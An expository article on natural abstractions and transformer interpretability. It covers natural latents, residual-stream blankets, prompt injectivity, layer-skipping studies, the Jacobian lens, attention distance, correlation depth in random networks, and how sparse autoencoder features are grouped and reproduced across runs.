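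Changing the variables can also reveal a real abstraction. A commenter on *natural latents the math* describes three boxes of donuts with the same proportion of big ones. Boxes 1 and 2 also have the same ratio of vanilla to chocolate, while box 3 has a different one. If the boxes are the chunks, the proportion of big donuts does not mediate between them, because boxes 1 and 2 also have the same flavor ratio. That ratio is not redundant, because it cannot be learned from box 3. Another commenter suggests treating size and flavor as separate variables, which makes the proportion of big donuts a natural latent over the sizes.

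The same commenter warns that a program that could split variables freely would find something in common among car tires, trees, hydrogen atoms, wallpapers and philosophy papers, because almost everything is slightly correlated with everything else. A good method should find no abstraction in such a collection. This is a reason to choose the variables before looking for latents, and to justify them by something other than the latents they produce.

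### Observers with different senses and goals

Some critics argue that abstractions depend on the observer even when the system is physical and local. Wentworth (2025), in *The Plan*, argues the opposite, using the example of a gas in a box. In this example, only the gas's energy, volume and number of molecules help predict the molecules' later motion, and this is true for a human, an alien or a superintelligence, because it follows from how the gas behaves.

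After a short time, nothing an observer could realistically measure would predict the position of one molecule better than the same three quantities, so even an observer who cared only about that position would not need a different summary. This argument assumes that measurements have limited precision, and Wentworth has accepted that the best summary depends on what an observer can detect.

*Abstractions are not Natural* extends this objection to an observer's environment, computing limits and goals. In its main example, an agent sees a 6 by 6 grid of black or white pixels and moves a cursor that can flip them. One agent scores points for black pixels in the top half and white pixels in the bottom half. An otherwise identical agent scores points for a white rim and a black middle. If both must use short programs, the first will probably learn the category "top half" and the second "middle".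 An agent with unlimited memory could list the right action for every situation and would need neither category.

Wentworth agreed that agents must share an environment, but not that they need similar senses or goals. Humans can't see infrared or radio waves, yet learned to detect and use them as their abilities grew. He said the agents' goals and constraints only have to reward general-purpose ability, and the agents have to achieve it. Weaker or more specialized agents will use only some of the natural abstractions in their environment, but these should come from a discrete set rather than a continuous range. Wentworth said that if capable agents with different goals did not converge, that would count against the hypothesis, which makes it testable. An agent could avoid abstractions by simulating every detail, but that would take an enormous amount of computation or data.

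The pixel game is a weak counterexample to natural latents. If the starting pixels are independent, the top half has no shared information for a latent to summarize, and the category "top half" comes only from the scoring rule. One commenter noted that if both agents played on the same board, each would need the other's categories to predict the other's moves. The finished boards also have a natural latent, which is the identity of the player. An observer who doesn't know which agent played can work it out from either the left or the right half, and the two halves are independent once the player is known.

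Goals still affect which latents people look for. A technician who repairs thermometers needs to know their errors, while a forecaster needs to know the weather, so they will compare different chunks. But a forecaster who examined the technician's chunks would find the same latent as the technician, because the data determine what those chunks share.

*Natural Latents: The Concepts* argues that people must often choose the same chunks in practice, because they usually learn what "dog" means from one to five examples. There are 2 to the power of 2⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ways to assign yes or no to all possible one-megabyte images, so a few examples can be enough only if learners already consider very few candidate categories. This is good evidence that humans share most of their candidate categories, but weaker evidence about other minds, because humans also share senses, surroundings and many goals.

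### A test with several distances

Anyone with a suitable dataset can check how much an abstraction depends on the choice of distance:

1. Choose the variables first, then at least three distances that rank pairs of variables differently.
2. For each distance, pick chunks that are far apart and find their latent using half of the data.
3. On the other half, check whether the chunks are nearly independent given the latent and whether each chunk predicts it. Discard latents that fail.
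4. Try to predict each remaining latent from the others, and keep the parts that appear under every distance.

For roughly linear data, the singular value decomposition that Wentworth used on the planar mesh can find the latents in step 2. For other data, one can train a small latent to maximize the sum of its mutual information with each chunk. *Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable* suggests that this is probably easier to compute than optimizing directly for mediation and redundancy.

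For example, suppose we have a table of thermometer readings from each of 1,000 cities, and add a climate effect G, with variance 1, that is the same for every reading in a city. Measuring distance in days gives the latent G + A(1), and measuring it between thermometers gives G + B(1). These latents have a correlation of 0.5 across the cities, and the part they share is G.

To isolate the climate, we need chunks that share no thermometers or days and contain many of each. The average of thermometers 1–100 over days 1–100 has a correlation of 0.98 with the average of thermometers 101–200 over days 101–200, almost entirely because of G. With one thermometer in each chunk, the correlation would be only about 0.5.

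The word-vector comparison is a simple version of the same test. Batman had the same kind of neighbors under every definition of context, while the kind of neighbors Hogwarts had changed with the definition. Agreement means little when the distances are similar, because context windows of five and six words would give nearly the same neighbors for almost any word.

A random split of the thermometer readings is also a poor check. Each half would contain about 100 readings from every thermometer and about 100 from every day, so all the errors and all the weather effects could be estimated from either half. The latent from this split would approximately determine the latents from both distances, including the parts that appear under only one of them.

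## Token position, layer depth and the residual stream in transformers

The thermometer table had two distances, days and meters, and each gave a different abstraction. A transformer has more than two. Its computation runs on a grid, with the tokens of a text along one side and the layers along the other. We can measure distance along either side, or along the connections between cells.

Each cell holds a vector of several thousand numbers. The successive vectors at one token position, from the first layer to the last, form that position's residual stream. A layer updates the stream in two steps, or sublayers. If h is the vector that enters the layer,

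ĥ = h + attention(h and the vectors at earlier positions)

h′ = ĥ + MLP(ĥ).

Attention averages information from the current position and all earlier ones, weighted by how well their vectors match. The MLP is a small network that works on one position at a time. Both sublayers add their output to the stream instead of replacing it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into a probability for every possible next token.

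This makes a transformer a graph in which each cell has an edge to the cells in the next layer at the same position and every later position. With 32 layers and a text of 10,000 tokens, the graph has 330,000 nodes and about 1.6 billion edges.

### Three distances to the same output

Suppose the first of the 10,000 tokens is a name that the model needs to predict what follows the last token. The two tokens are 9,999 positions apart, and 32 layers separate the input from the output. The shortest path is only one sublayer long if we count the sublayers that information passes through and not the additions that carry the residual stream past them. A single attention sublayer can copy the name to the last position, and the residual stream can carry it through the other layers.

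| Starting token | Token gap | Layers to the output | Fewest sublayers on a path |
|---|---|---|---|
| First of 10,000 | 9,999 | 32 | 1 |
| Next to last | 1 | 32 | 1 |
| Last | 0 | 32 | 0 |

In the graph, the first token and the next-to-last one differ only in how many tokens separate them from the last position, and the larger gap is no harder to cross. Hop distance between positions is equally uninformative, because all the positions in one layer influence the last position in the next and so count as its neighbors, however long the text is. Paths are even shorter here than in a random graph.

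Most paths are much longer than the shortest one. The 32 layers have 64 sublayers, and information can go through or around each one, which gives 2⁶⁴ paths, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. The number of sublayers on a random path is distributed like the number of heads in 64 coin flips, with a mean of 32 and a standard deviation of √(64 × ¼) = 4. About 97% of paths pass through between 24 and 40 sublayers, and only 64 paths pass through exactly one.

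This count weights every route equally. If each sublayer's output is only a tenth as large as the stream it joins, a route's weight falls by a factor of ten for each sublayer it passes through, and the weighted average falls from 32 to about 6. The sum over routes is also only an approximation, because a sublayer responds to its whole input, not to each route's contribution separately. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) suspect in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* that transformers learn to use these short routes, and so behave partly like a collection of shallow networks whose outputs are combined.

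### Which sets of vectors are blankets

The residual vectors after any layer together form a Markov blanket between the earlier layers and the later ones. For example, layer 11 and everything after it use only the vectors that layer 10 passes on, so someone who had all those vectors could compute the output without seeing the text. The layers therefore form a chain of blankets, as the Telephone Theorem requires.

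The vector at a single position is not a blanket, because layer 11 at position 500, for example, also takes input from the vectors at positions 1 to 499, which carry information from the early layers that the vector at position 500 may lack. The outputs of a layer's sublayers are not a blanket either, even at all positions together, because the residual stream carries information around them.

Separating early tokens from late ones is harder still. The vectors at position 500 in every layer don't separate position 499 from position 501, because position 501 can attend directly to position 499. A blanket between early and late tokens has to include what every layer stores for all the earlier positions. The text is a much smaller blanket, because the model computes all of those vectors from it. For 10,000 tokens, the text takes about 170,000 bits, while one layer of a model with 4,096 numbers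 per vector holds 41 million numbers.

Neither the early text nor its stored vectors count as a summary, so a transformer has no small blankets when distance is measured along the text. When distance is measured in layers, its blankets are all the same size.

### Why depth need not lose information

By the data processing inequality, information about the prompt can't increase from one layer to the next, but it doesn't have to decrease. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that in standard transformer language models, different prompts almost surely lead to different vectors at the last position. A function that always gives different outputs for different inputs is injective, so one can in principle recover its input from its output.

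The proof takes two different prompts and treats the squared distance between their final vectors as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, meaning that it equals its power series near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first possibility by constructing one setting of the weights for which the distance is not zero. Weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution therefore have probability zero of giving both prompts the same final vector. Because there are finitely many prompts up to a given length, the result extends to all of them at once. Training preserves the property because a step of gradient descent, the usual training method, cannot map a region of weights with positive volume into a set with zero volume.

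They also looked for collisions in trained models. Among 100,000 prompts, or about 5 billion pairs, they found none in any model or layer. The smallest distance between two final vectors in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.62, far above their collision threshold of 0.000001. They then wrote an algorithm that recovers a prompt token by token from the vectors at all positions in one layer. It reconstructed all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens without error, taking 28 seconds each on average.

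The theorem applies to whole models that take prompts as input. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that transformer components such as normalization and attention are not injective on arbitrary vectors, so different vectors can produce the same output. Text avoids these collisions because it supplies only a discrete set of starting vectors.

It also matters whether the vectors hold exact real numbers. A vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each has 65,536 bits. Llama-3.1-8B has about 128,000 possible tokens, or 17 bits per token, so at this precision a single final vector can't be different for every sequence once sequences are longer than about 3,900 tokens. The vectors at all positions together don't have this limit, because each new token adds another vector.

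Because the map from prompts to activations is injective, the exact natural latent between any two layers is the entire prompt. For example, take the full sets of vectors after layers 10 and 20 as two chunks. Each chunk determines the prompt, so the prompt is redundant. The prompt also determines both chunks, so it mediates between them. To find a smaller abstraction, we have to ask which information the later layers use.

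### Skipping, swapping and scrambling layers

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) tested what later layers use by skipping one layer at a time in Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers. They ran the model on ten grade-school math problems, passed the skipped layer's input on unchanged, and measured how much the outputs of all later layers changed.

Skipping a layer in the first half changed the later layers substantially, while skipping one in the second half changed them little. The late layers still affected the next token the model predicted. To isolate the effect on later tokens, Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer only at positions before a chosen point and measured the change at positions after it. Apart from a few layers near the top, the second half had almost no effect on later tokens.

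In *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024) used a harsher intervention on four models and four tasks, replacing the vectors of earlier tokens at one layer with random vectors. This often had little or no effect on performance in the last 30–50% of the layers, but in earlier layers it could reduce performance to chance.

Formally, the vectors at all positions are a blanket at every layer, and the prompt can be recovered from them even near the top. But late in the network, the model could do nearly as well on these tasks without the vectors at earlier positions, because by then the vector at the current position contains most of what the prediction needs.

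Deleting a layer does little damage unless it is the first. Lad and colleagues deleted single layers, and swapped neighboring ones, in GPT-2 and Pythia models of 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The models kept 72–95% of their original prediction accuracy, measured by comparing the most likely next token before and after each change on a million tokens of text. Swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one. Deleting or swapping the first layer ruined the models' predictions, probably because that layer helps complete the initial token vectors.

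Residual connections are a likely reason for this robustness. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found the same pattern when deleting layers, and cites earlier work on image networks in which only those with residual connections tolerated the loss of a layer. Without residual connections, each layer receives only the previous layer's output.

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, asked whether larger models or harder problems use a greater share of the layers. They tested Qwen-2.5 models with 28 to 64 layers on tasks ranging from common-sense sentence completion to competition mathematics. One measure of effective depth is the layer where updates stop canceling what is in the residual stream and start reinforcing it. On grade-school problems, this point came 75% of the way through the 1.5B instruction-tuned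 model and 73% of the way through the 32B one. Neither harder tasks nor training for long chains of reasoning moved it later.

The estimate of effective depth depends on the measure, however. When Hu and colleagues instead used the layer where the model's five most likely tokens began to resemble its final choices, the figures for the same two models were 86% and 95%. By one measure, the effective depth of a 1.5B model was layer 1 for one task and layer 24 for another. The evidence that models have a roughly constant effective depth is stronger than the evidence for any particular figure.

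### Reading the middle layers

A second approach translates the vectors in the middle of a network into words. The logit lens applies the model's final conversion step directly to an intermediate vector, skipping the remaining layers. This works well for late layers but less well for early ones, which may represent the same concept in a different direction than late layers do.

Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduces the Jacobian lens to correct for this. For each layer, the researchers measured how a small change in the residual vector affects what the model is likely to write, now or later, and averaged the results over 1,000 prompts. This gives one direction per vocabulary token, and the lens lists the tokens whose directions are strongest in a given vector.

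*J-Space* (2026), an independent explanation of the method, compares the two lenses on Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers, using a prompt about the animal that spins webs. The logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26, while the Jacobian lens showed "spiders" at layer 21 and ranked it first from layers 22 to 24. The layer at which a concept seems to arise therefore depends on the lens used.

Anthropic's researchers found three bands of layers in Claude models. In roughly the first third, the lens gave mostly noise. From there until shortly before the output, it gave coherent concepts that often appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. In the last few layers, it mostly gave the next token.

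The noise in the early band could come from the lens itself, so the researchers ran a test that did not use it. They fed Claude Sonnet 4.5 an ordinary sentence containing a blend of two country names and varied the proportions. In early layers, the vector at that position changed smoothly with the proportions. From about the layer where the lens output became readable, the vector stayed close to the one for either country and switched sharply between them. This is good evidence that the boundary is a property of the model.

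About 25 of the lens's concept directions are typically active at once, and they explain at most 10% of the variation in residual stream vectors beyond what random directions would. Yet in the middle band, the next MLP amplifies these directions up to about ten times as much as random ones. With the active directions removed, Sonnet 4.5 could still classify sentiment and extract answers from a passage, but it became worse than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 at summarizing, translating and reasoning in several steps.

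The stream therefore contains the prompt's full content, and a small part of that content feeds many later computations. This reuse is closer than injectivity to what the theory of natural abstractions requires. The researchers did not test whether the small part makes layers independent, and its usefulness for some tasks does not establish mediation.

*A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic commissioned, finds the evidence for such a working memory persuasive and reports reproducing the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B. It expects the lens to miss concepts that no single token expresses and to produce false positives. It found the arithmetic results especially convincing because the intermediate answers appeared in separate bands of layers, in the right order. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens on Claude Opus 4.5 showed 21, then 42, then 49.

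This seems to conflict with Csordás and colleagues, who found no sign that problems with more steps shift computation to deeper layers. But their score averages the influence of each layer, and a three-step calculation could fit inside the same middle band of layers as a one-step calculation. Depth can therefore track the order of steps within a calculation without measuring how difficult the calculation is.

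### How far back attention reaches

The graph lets any token attend to any earlier one, but trained models do not use all distances equally. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) measured average attention at distances of 5 to 95 tokens in small models. The table shows how far attention fell from its level at 5 tokens.

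| Tokens back | GPT-2 | Llama-3.2-1B | OPT-1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52% | 45% | 38% |
| 20 | 76% | 67% | 58% |
| 50 | 90% | 85% | 79% |
| 80 | 92% | 90% | 82% |

The curves fall steeply and then flatten, but how fast they fall did not predict how well a model could retrieve one fact from among several similar ones. When Dangal and Shakya altered the models to attend 16–24% more to punctuation and words such as "of" and "the", retrieval did not consistently improve. Average attention is therefore a poor measure of how far information travels.

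In *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, Oskin (2026) measured where the attention of all 1,024 Mistral-7B heads (the parallel units of an attention sublayer) went at 102,400 positions in four novels. About 60% of it went to "sinks", such as the first token, which heads attend to when there is nothing useful to retrieve. Of the rest, just over half went to the current token and the 64 before it, and 18% went to content words farther back.

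Those few long-range reads can span tens of thousands of tokens. Oskin planted an item and three similar decoys in a long document, then asked models about the item. When the question contained the item's key word, Mistral-7B answered correctly about nine times in ten from 32,000 tokens away, and Llama-3.1-70B did so from 128,000. When the question described the item without sharing a content word with it, the models succeeded at least nine times in ten from 1,000 tokens away, but only 0–16% of the time at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens.

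The exact distance to a token hardly matters beyond the nearest few thousand tokens. Transformers such as Mistral-7B encode a token's position by rotating parts of its vector, and Oskin edited the rotations to give distant tokens false positions. Mistral-7B still found single planted items under 25 different edits, including one that put every distant token at the same position. It failed when an edit put a token at distance zero, and it got worse when edits put tokens at distances well beyond the length of its training texts.

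So for distant text, shared words measure nearness better than token counts do. A passage about "the cat" 100,000 tokens back is close to a question about "the cat" but very far from one about "the pet". The distance also depends on the steps the model takes to reach the passage. Oskin found that the model could reach a described passage if it first wrote the name of the thing described, because the name then served as the shared word.

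These are open models from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may match descriptions over longer gaps. Token counts also poorly predicted what stayed active in Anthropic's experiments. Sonnet 4.5 read 80-word lists, and the researchers checked which words the Jacobian lens showed at each comma. When the words were unrelated, the lens showed only about six of those already read. When all the words were animals, it showed nearly the whole category after the first few, including animals not yet read. When the list switched from animals to colors, the animals disappeared within a few words, but words stayed for a long time if the category didn't change.

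### Correlation depth in random networks

An older theory asks how quickly a network loses the difference between two inputs as depth increases. Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Information Propagation*, studied untrained networks with random weights and no attention or residual connections. Let c be the correlation between the vectors that two inputs produce at the same layer. When the inputs are nearly alike, each layer multiplies the difference 1 − c by

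χ₁ = σ_w² × E[φ′(√q z)²],

where σ_w² sets the variance of the weights, φ′ is the slope of the network's nonlinear function, q is the signal's long-run variance and z is a standard Gaussian variable.

If χ₁ is below 1, the difference falls as exp(−ℓ/ξ) after ℓ layers, where ξ = −1/ln χ₁ is the correlation depth. For χ₁ = 0.9, ξ is about 9.5 layers, and only about 0.1% of the difference remains after 64 layers. If χ₁ is above 1, similar inputs move apart until their correlation reaches a fixed lower value. At χ₁ = 1, a boundary researchers call the edge of chaos, ξ is infinite. On two standard image datasets, Schoenholz and colleagues could train networks only when the depth was not much larger than ξ.

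An infinite ξ does not mean that nothing is lost. Caesar (2026), in *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks*, gives the formula for very wide networks with smooth nonlinear functions at the edge of chaos. An initial difference ε₀ shrinks to

ε₀ / (1 + κε₀ℓ),

where κ depends on the curvature of the nonlinear function. With κ = 0.1, differences of 0.5 and 0.1 become 0.083 and 0.05 after 100 layers, and 0.0098 and 0.0091 after 1,000. Every pair of inputs ends up about equally similar, so the network slowly forgets which pairs were more alike.

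Real networks have limited width, which makes distances fluctuate from layer to layer. Caesar shows that in most narrow networks these fluctuations shrink the difference between inputs even when χ₁ is exactly 1, so the initial weights must be slightly larger. The correction to σ_w² is about 8/N for one common type of network with N units per layer. Gradients, the signals used to adjust the weights, behave the same way. In a network 64 units wide, the typical squared gradient fell to 8% of its original size over 96 layers without the correction, and to 83% with it.

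Residual connections slow the decay because each layer adds a small update to a vector that it otherwise preserves. Suppose the update by itself would reduce the difference between two inputs to 0.9 of its value, and that random weights make the updates uncorrelated with the stream. If the update's variance is r times the stream's, the new difference is a weighted average of the two:

(1 + 0.9r) / (1 + r) times the old one.

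For r = 0.1, the factor rises from 0.9 to 0.991, and the correlation depth grows from 9.5 layers to about 110. In transformers, r also shrinks with depth, because updates accumulate in the stream while normalization keeps each new one about the same size at the start of training. If the initial vector and every update have equal variance, 68% of the difference remains after 64 sublayers, compared with 0.1% without residual connections.

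These calculations describe untrained networks. In the trained models that Nikolaou and colleagues tested, the smallest distance between two prompts' vectors grew with depth. In Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from 0.001 after the first layer to 0.62 after the last. Part of that growth comes from the residual stream's vectors getting longer, as Csordás and colleagues observed in Llama 3.1 70B. Correlation depth is compatible with injectivity because a difference that shrinks by a constant factor at each layer never reaches zero, although it can become too small to survive rounding or noise.

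### Depth as a renormalization scale

The formula for χ₁ resembles renormalization. Each layer acts like one round of coarse-graining, and χ₁ determines whether a small difference dies out or grows, as the copying strength λ did when we grouped the clerks' sheets into pairs. *Criticality versus uniformity in deep neural networks* (2023) treats ξ as a correlation length that diverges at a critical point, as it does in a magnet. This suggests that depth can be read as scale, with early layers handling fine detail and later layers handling broad features.

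Some evidence from trained transformers supports this reading. Lad and colleagues found that early layers give more of their attention to the previous five tokens than later layers do, as expected if a model first assembles words and then larger units. But in Oskin's count, which leaves out the sinks, the current token and the 64 before it received 48–57% of attention in every group of layers. Csordás and colleagues also note that less attention to the last five tokens could mean that a layer spreads its attention more widely, without reading from any particular distance.

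Coarse-graining must also discard information. Grouping a grid into 2 by 2 blocks twice leaves a sixteenth of the variables, but a transformer has as many vectors after its last layer as before its first. The blocks in a grid contain neighbors, while attention can combine any two positions at any layer. Injectivity rules out exact loss of information, so a transformer that coarse-grains must do so by no longer using information that is still in the residual stream.

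The order of the steps is another problem. Blocks of four have to exist before they can be grouped into larger blocks, but Lad and colleagues could swap neighboring middle layers with little effect. A layer also doesn't correspond to a fixed change of scale. Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps to predict the vectors of the 48-layer Qwen 2.5 14B from those of the 28-layer Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so layer 14 of the small model corresponds to about layer 24 of the large one.

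In the last layers, the scale goes back down. Anthropic's researchers measured how often the top concept at one token was still the top concept at nearby tokens. This persistence was close to chance in early layers, highest in the middle band and close to chance again at the end, where the model has to predict one specific next token. If persistence along the text measures scale, the middle layers hold the coarsest description of a passage.

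## Grouping a model's internal features under different distances

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its own list of directions, which researchers interpret afterward, whereas each direction in the Jacobian lens belongs to a word in the vocabulary. To group an SAE's directions into larger concepts, researchers have to decide which are near each other.

An SAE is a small network that rebuilds a model's vectors from a long list of directions, using only a few at a time. For a vector h, it computes

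h ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_F d_F.

Here b is a fixed vector, dᵢ is the direction of feature i, and zᵢ is its activation, which is never negative and is zero for most features. A feature fires when its activation is above zero. The SAE calculates zᵢ with separate weights eᵢ, so the direction that detects a feature can differ from the direction that rebuilds the vector. A typical SAE for GPT-2, whose vectors have 768 numbers, has 16,384 features, of which 64 fire on each token. People usually work out what a feature stands for by reading the texts it fires on.

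Researchers use several kinds of nearness between features:

- **Direction:** the angle between dᵢ and dⱼ is small. Cosine similarity measures this, with 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite ones.
- **Firing:** both features fire on the same tokens or in the same passages.
- **Causal effect:** removing one feature changes the activation of the other.
- **Layers:** the two are versions of one feature in neighboring layers.

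These distances can disagree completely about whether two features are close. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied features that fire on more than a tenth of all tokens. Many come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. Cosine similarity places the members of a pair nearly as far apart as possible, yet they describe two ends of the same line. When the researchers removed the space spanned by these features and trained a new SAE on the remainder, it learned almost no such features. This suggests that the lines come from the model rather than from the SAE's training.

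### Do features that fire together lie together?

In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) in Max Tegmark's group at MIT tested whether features with similar directions also tend to fire together. They ran 50,000 documents through Gemma 2 2B and recorded which of about 16,000 features in layer 12 fired. They split the documents into 256-token blocks and counted two features as co-occurring if both fired anywhere in the same block. Using only these counts, they sorted the features into groups, which they called lobes.

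They tried five measures of co-occurrence. Simple matching is the share of blocks in which both features fire or neither does. The Jaccard similarity is the number of blocks where both fire, divided by the number where at least one does. The Dice and overlap coefficients are variations on the Jaccard similarity. The phi coefficient is the ordinary correlation between two yes/no variables, and it produced the lobes that best matched the features' directions.

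The phi lobes matched groups based on cosine similarity far better than chance, with mutual information 954 standard deviations above the value for shuffled labels. A classifier that saw only a feature's direction predicted its lobe with an accuracy 74 standard deviations above that for random directions. With 16,000 features, even a correlation of 0.1 would be about 13 standard deviations from zero, so these figures do not measure how strong the relationship is.

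The lobes were also very broad. When the features were divided into two lobes, one fired mainly on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. The code and mathematics lobe appeared under every measure of co-occurrence.

Direction is a poor guide to finer groups. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) tested which similarity measures recovered the groups among nine features from Llama-3.1-8B, three each for colors, days of the week and temperatures. Cosine similarity and the correlation between activations failed. The two measures that worked well were the probability that one feature fires when another does and the coupling between two features in an Ising model. The model has a separate coupling for every pair of features, which measures the link between the two after accounting for all the others.

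Cosine similarity fails because of the shape of the concepts. Days of the week lie roughly on a circle in the model's vector space, and an SAE tends to cover the circle with features that each respond to one stretch of it, which Bhalla and colleagues call tiling. If seven features pointed in equally spaced directions around a circle, the features for neighboring days would have a cosine similarity of 0.62, and those for days three apart would have −0.90.

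Such features rarely fire on the same token, because a word that means Monday doesn't also mean Tuesday. Most measures of co-occurrence barely reflect this. The table compares pairs of features that each fire on 1% of tokens. The last column gives the coupling for a pair considered alone, which is a quarter of the logarithm of the odds ratio.

| How the two features fire | Simple matching | Jaccard | Phi | Ising coupling |
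|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.980 | 0.005 | 0 | 0 |
| Together 100 times less often than chance | 0.980 | 0.00005 | −0.01 | −1.16 |
| Together half the time | 0.990 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 1.32 |

Only the coupling clearly separates features that exclude each other from unrelated ones. A strong coupling, whether positive or negative, suggests that two features belong to the same concept. The length of text used to compare features also matters, as the context window did for word vectors, because features for Monday and Tuesday are seldom active on the same token but often active in the same passage of 256 tokens.

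The test on nine features was small, but Bhalla and colleagues also applied the couplings to a full SAE without labels. They again found separate groups for temperature and colors, along with one for political bias and an unexpected one for measurement error in scientific writing.

Direction works better for finding duplicate features. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) argues that the right measure of redundancy is the cosine similarity between the directions that features use to rebuild the model's activations, because similarity in the weights that detect features may only reflect the pressure to fire rarely. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compared features from two SAEs for GPT-2. Among pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.5, direction accounted for 87% of the variation in how similarly the features fired.

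### Causal effects between layers

Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, compared features' directions with their causal effects. In Pythia-160M, they looked for triples made up of one feature from the residual stream after layer 7, one from the output of layer 8's MLP, and one from the residual stream after layer 8. They removed the MLP feature and checked whether the last feature's activation changed by at least two of its standard deviations.

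Of 262,735 candidate triples, 38,125 passed the test for a strong effect. In 88% of those, both earlier features had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with the feature they affected. Inferring a strong effect from high similarity is safer. When the MLP feature's similarity to the target was at least 0.7, removing it had a strong effect in 70% of cases, compared with 14.5% overall.

Two features can jointly activate a third even if neither is very similar to it. Suppose the third feature fires when the activation vector extends more than 1 unit along its direction, and two earlier features each add a vector of length 1 whose cosine similarity to that direction is 0.6. Either alone reaches 0.6, but together they reach 1.2.

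In Gemma-3-4B, 54% of the strong effects had low similarity on both sides, and ranking by the MLP feature's similarity recovered 68% of them. Droste and colleagues tested only the 30,000 highest-ranked triples in that model, so the two percentages are not directly comparable.

A feature can have a matching direction and still hardly ever fire, because firing depends on the detecting weights. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.657 between how well a feature's direction matched a known target and how specific the effect of removing the feature was. The direction match therefore accounts for less than half of the variation in specificity.

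### Feature lists that change from run to run

All these distances are defined on a fixed list of features, but that list depends on the SAE. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They paired the features of two SAEs to maximize the average cosine similarity between partners. They counted a feature as shared if matching by detecting direction and matching by rebuilding direction gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in both.

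Two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for Pythia-160M, each with about 32,000 features, shared 42% of their features. Two for Llama 3 8B, each with 131,000 features, shared 30%. Among nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of a given SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight. Many unshared features had clear meanings, such as words common in legal and licensing text.

The size of an SAE also affects which features it finds. Leask and colleagues found that 657 features in an SAE with 1,536 features had no close match in an SAE with 768. Adding such features to the smaller SAE usually improved it, so it had missed information. They also trained a second SAE on the directions of a large SAE's 49,152 features, and it split many of those features into parts. For example, a feature for Albert Einstein became a combination of features for science, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words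 starting with a capital E.

Sparsity encourages such combinations. With three colors and three shapes, a small SAE can learn six features and use two for each object. A larger one can learn a feature for each of the nine combinations, such as "blue square", and use only one for each object.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, reply that unique features may still exist. They prove that if a model's vectors are sparse sums of well-separated directions, no other list of directions can describe every vector exactly with fewer features per vector. Any shorter list must use at least twice as many features for some vectors. They assume that the amount of each feature can vary freely. For example, if one object's vector contains twice as much "blue" as "square" and another's contains the reverse, no single "blue square" direction can reproduce both vectors.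 The disagreement with Leask and colleagues depends partly on whether real features vary in strength or are simply on or off.

Peng and colleagues also predict that larger SAEs should contain the most common features of smaller ones and add rarer ones. In two models that turn texts into vectors, about 70% of the features in SAEs of size 4,000 had matches in every larger SAE, up to size 131,000. SAEs trained on different text collections shared 26–59% of their features. Broad features that split into narrower ones sometimes reappeared in larger SAEs, as the theory predicts.

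Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and 10% reappeared in at most 5% of them. The stable features fired more often and were mostly responsible for rebuilding the vectors and preserving the model's predictions. The unstable features mostly responded to fragments of words, capital letters and punctuation.

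The unstable features still occupied much the same region of the vector space in every run. In an artificial test, Gerasimov and colleagues placed 20 of 100 true features in a single plane. Those 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, while the other 80 reappeared in nearly every run. Many sets of directions describe a plane equally well, so different runs can find different sets. The same ambiguity affects curved concepts such as the days of the week. Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that it explains every unstable feature.

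The measure of similarity seems to matter less here than the choice of SAE and model. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) paired features in an image model either by direction or by the images on which they fired, and the SAE designs ranked in the same order both ways. A design that keeps a fixed number of the largest activations was more consistent across runs than one that penalizes total activation, whereas Paulo and Belrose found the reverse in language models.

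### One feature across several layers

Each SAE usually covers one layer, so a feature that persists through ten layers may appear in ten SAEs. One remedy is to match features across SAEs by direction, but this can mislead. Paulo and Belrose point out that a widely used collection of SAEs for the Gemma models started every layer's SAE from the same random seed, which could have made features in neighboring layers look more alike.

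A crosscoder learns one list of features for several layers together, so features don't have to be matched between layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes two kinds, one that uses information only from the current and earlier layers and one that can use any layer. In both, each feature has one activation for all the layers and a separate direction in each. Features are therefore identified by their firing patterns, even if their directions change between layers.

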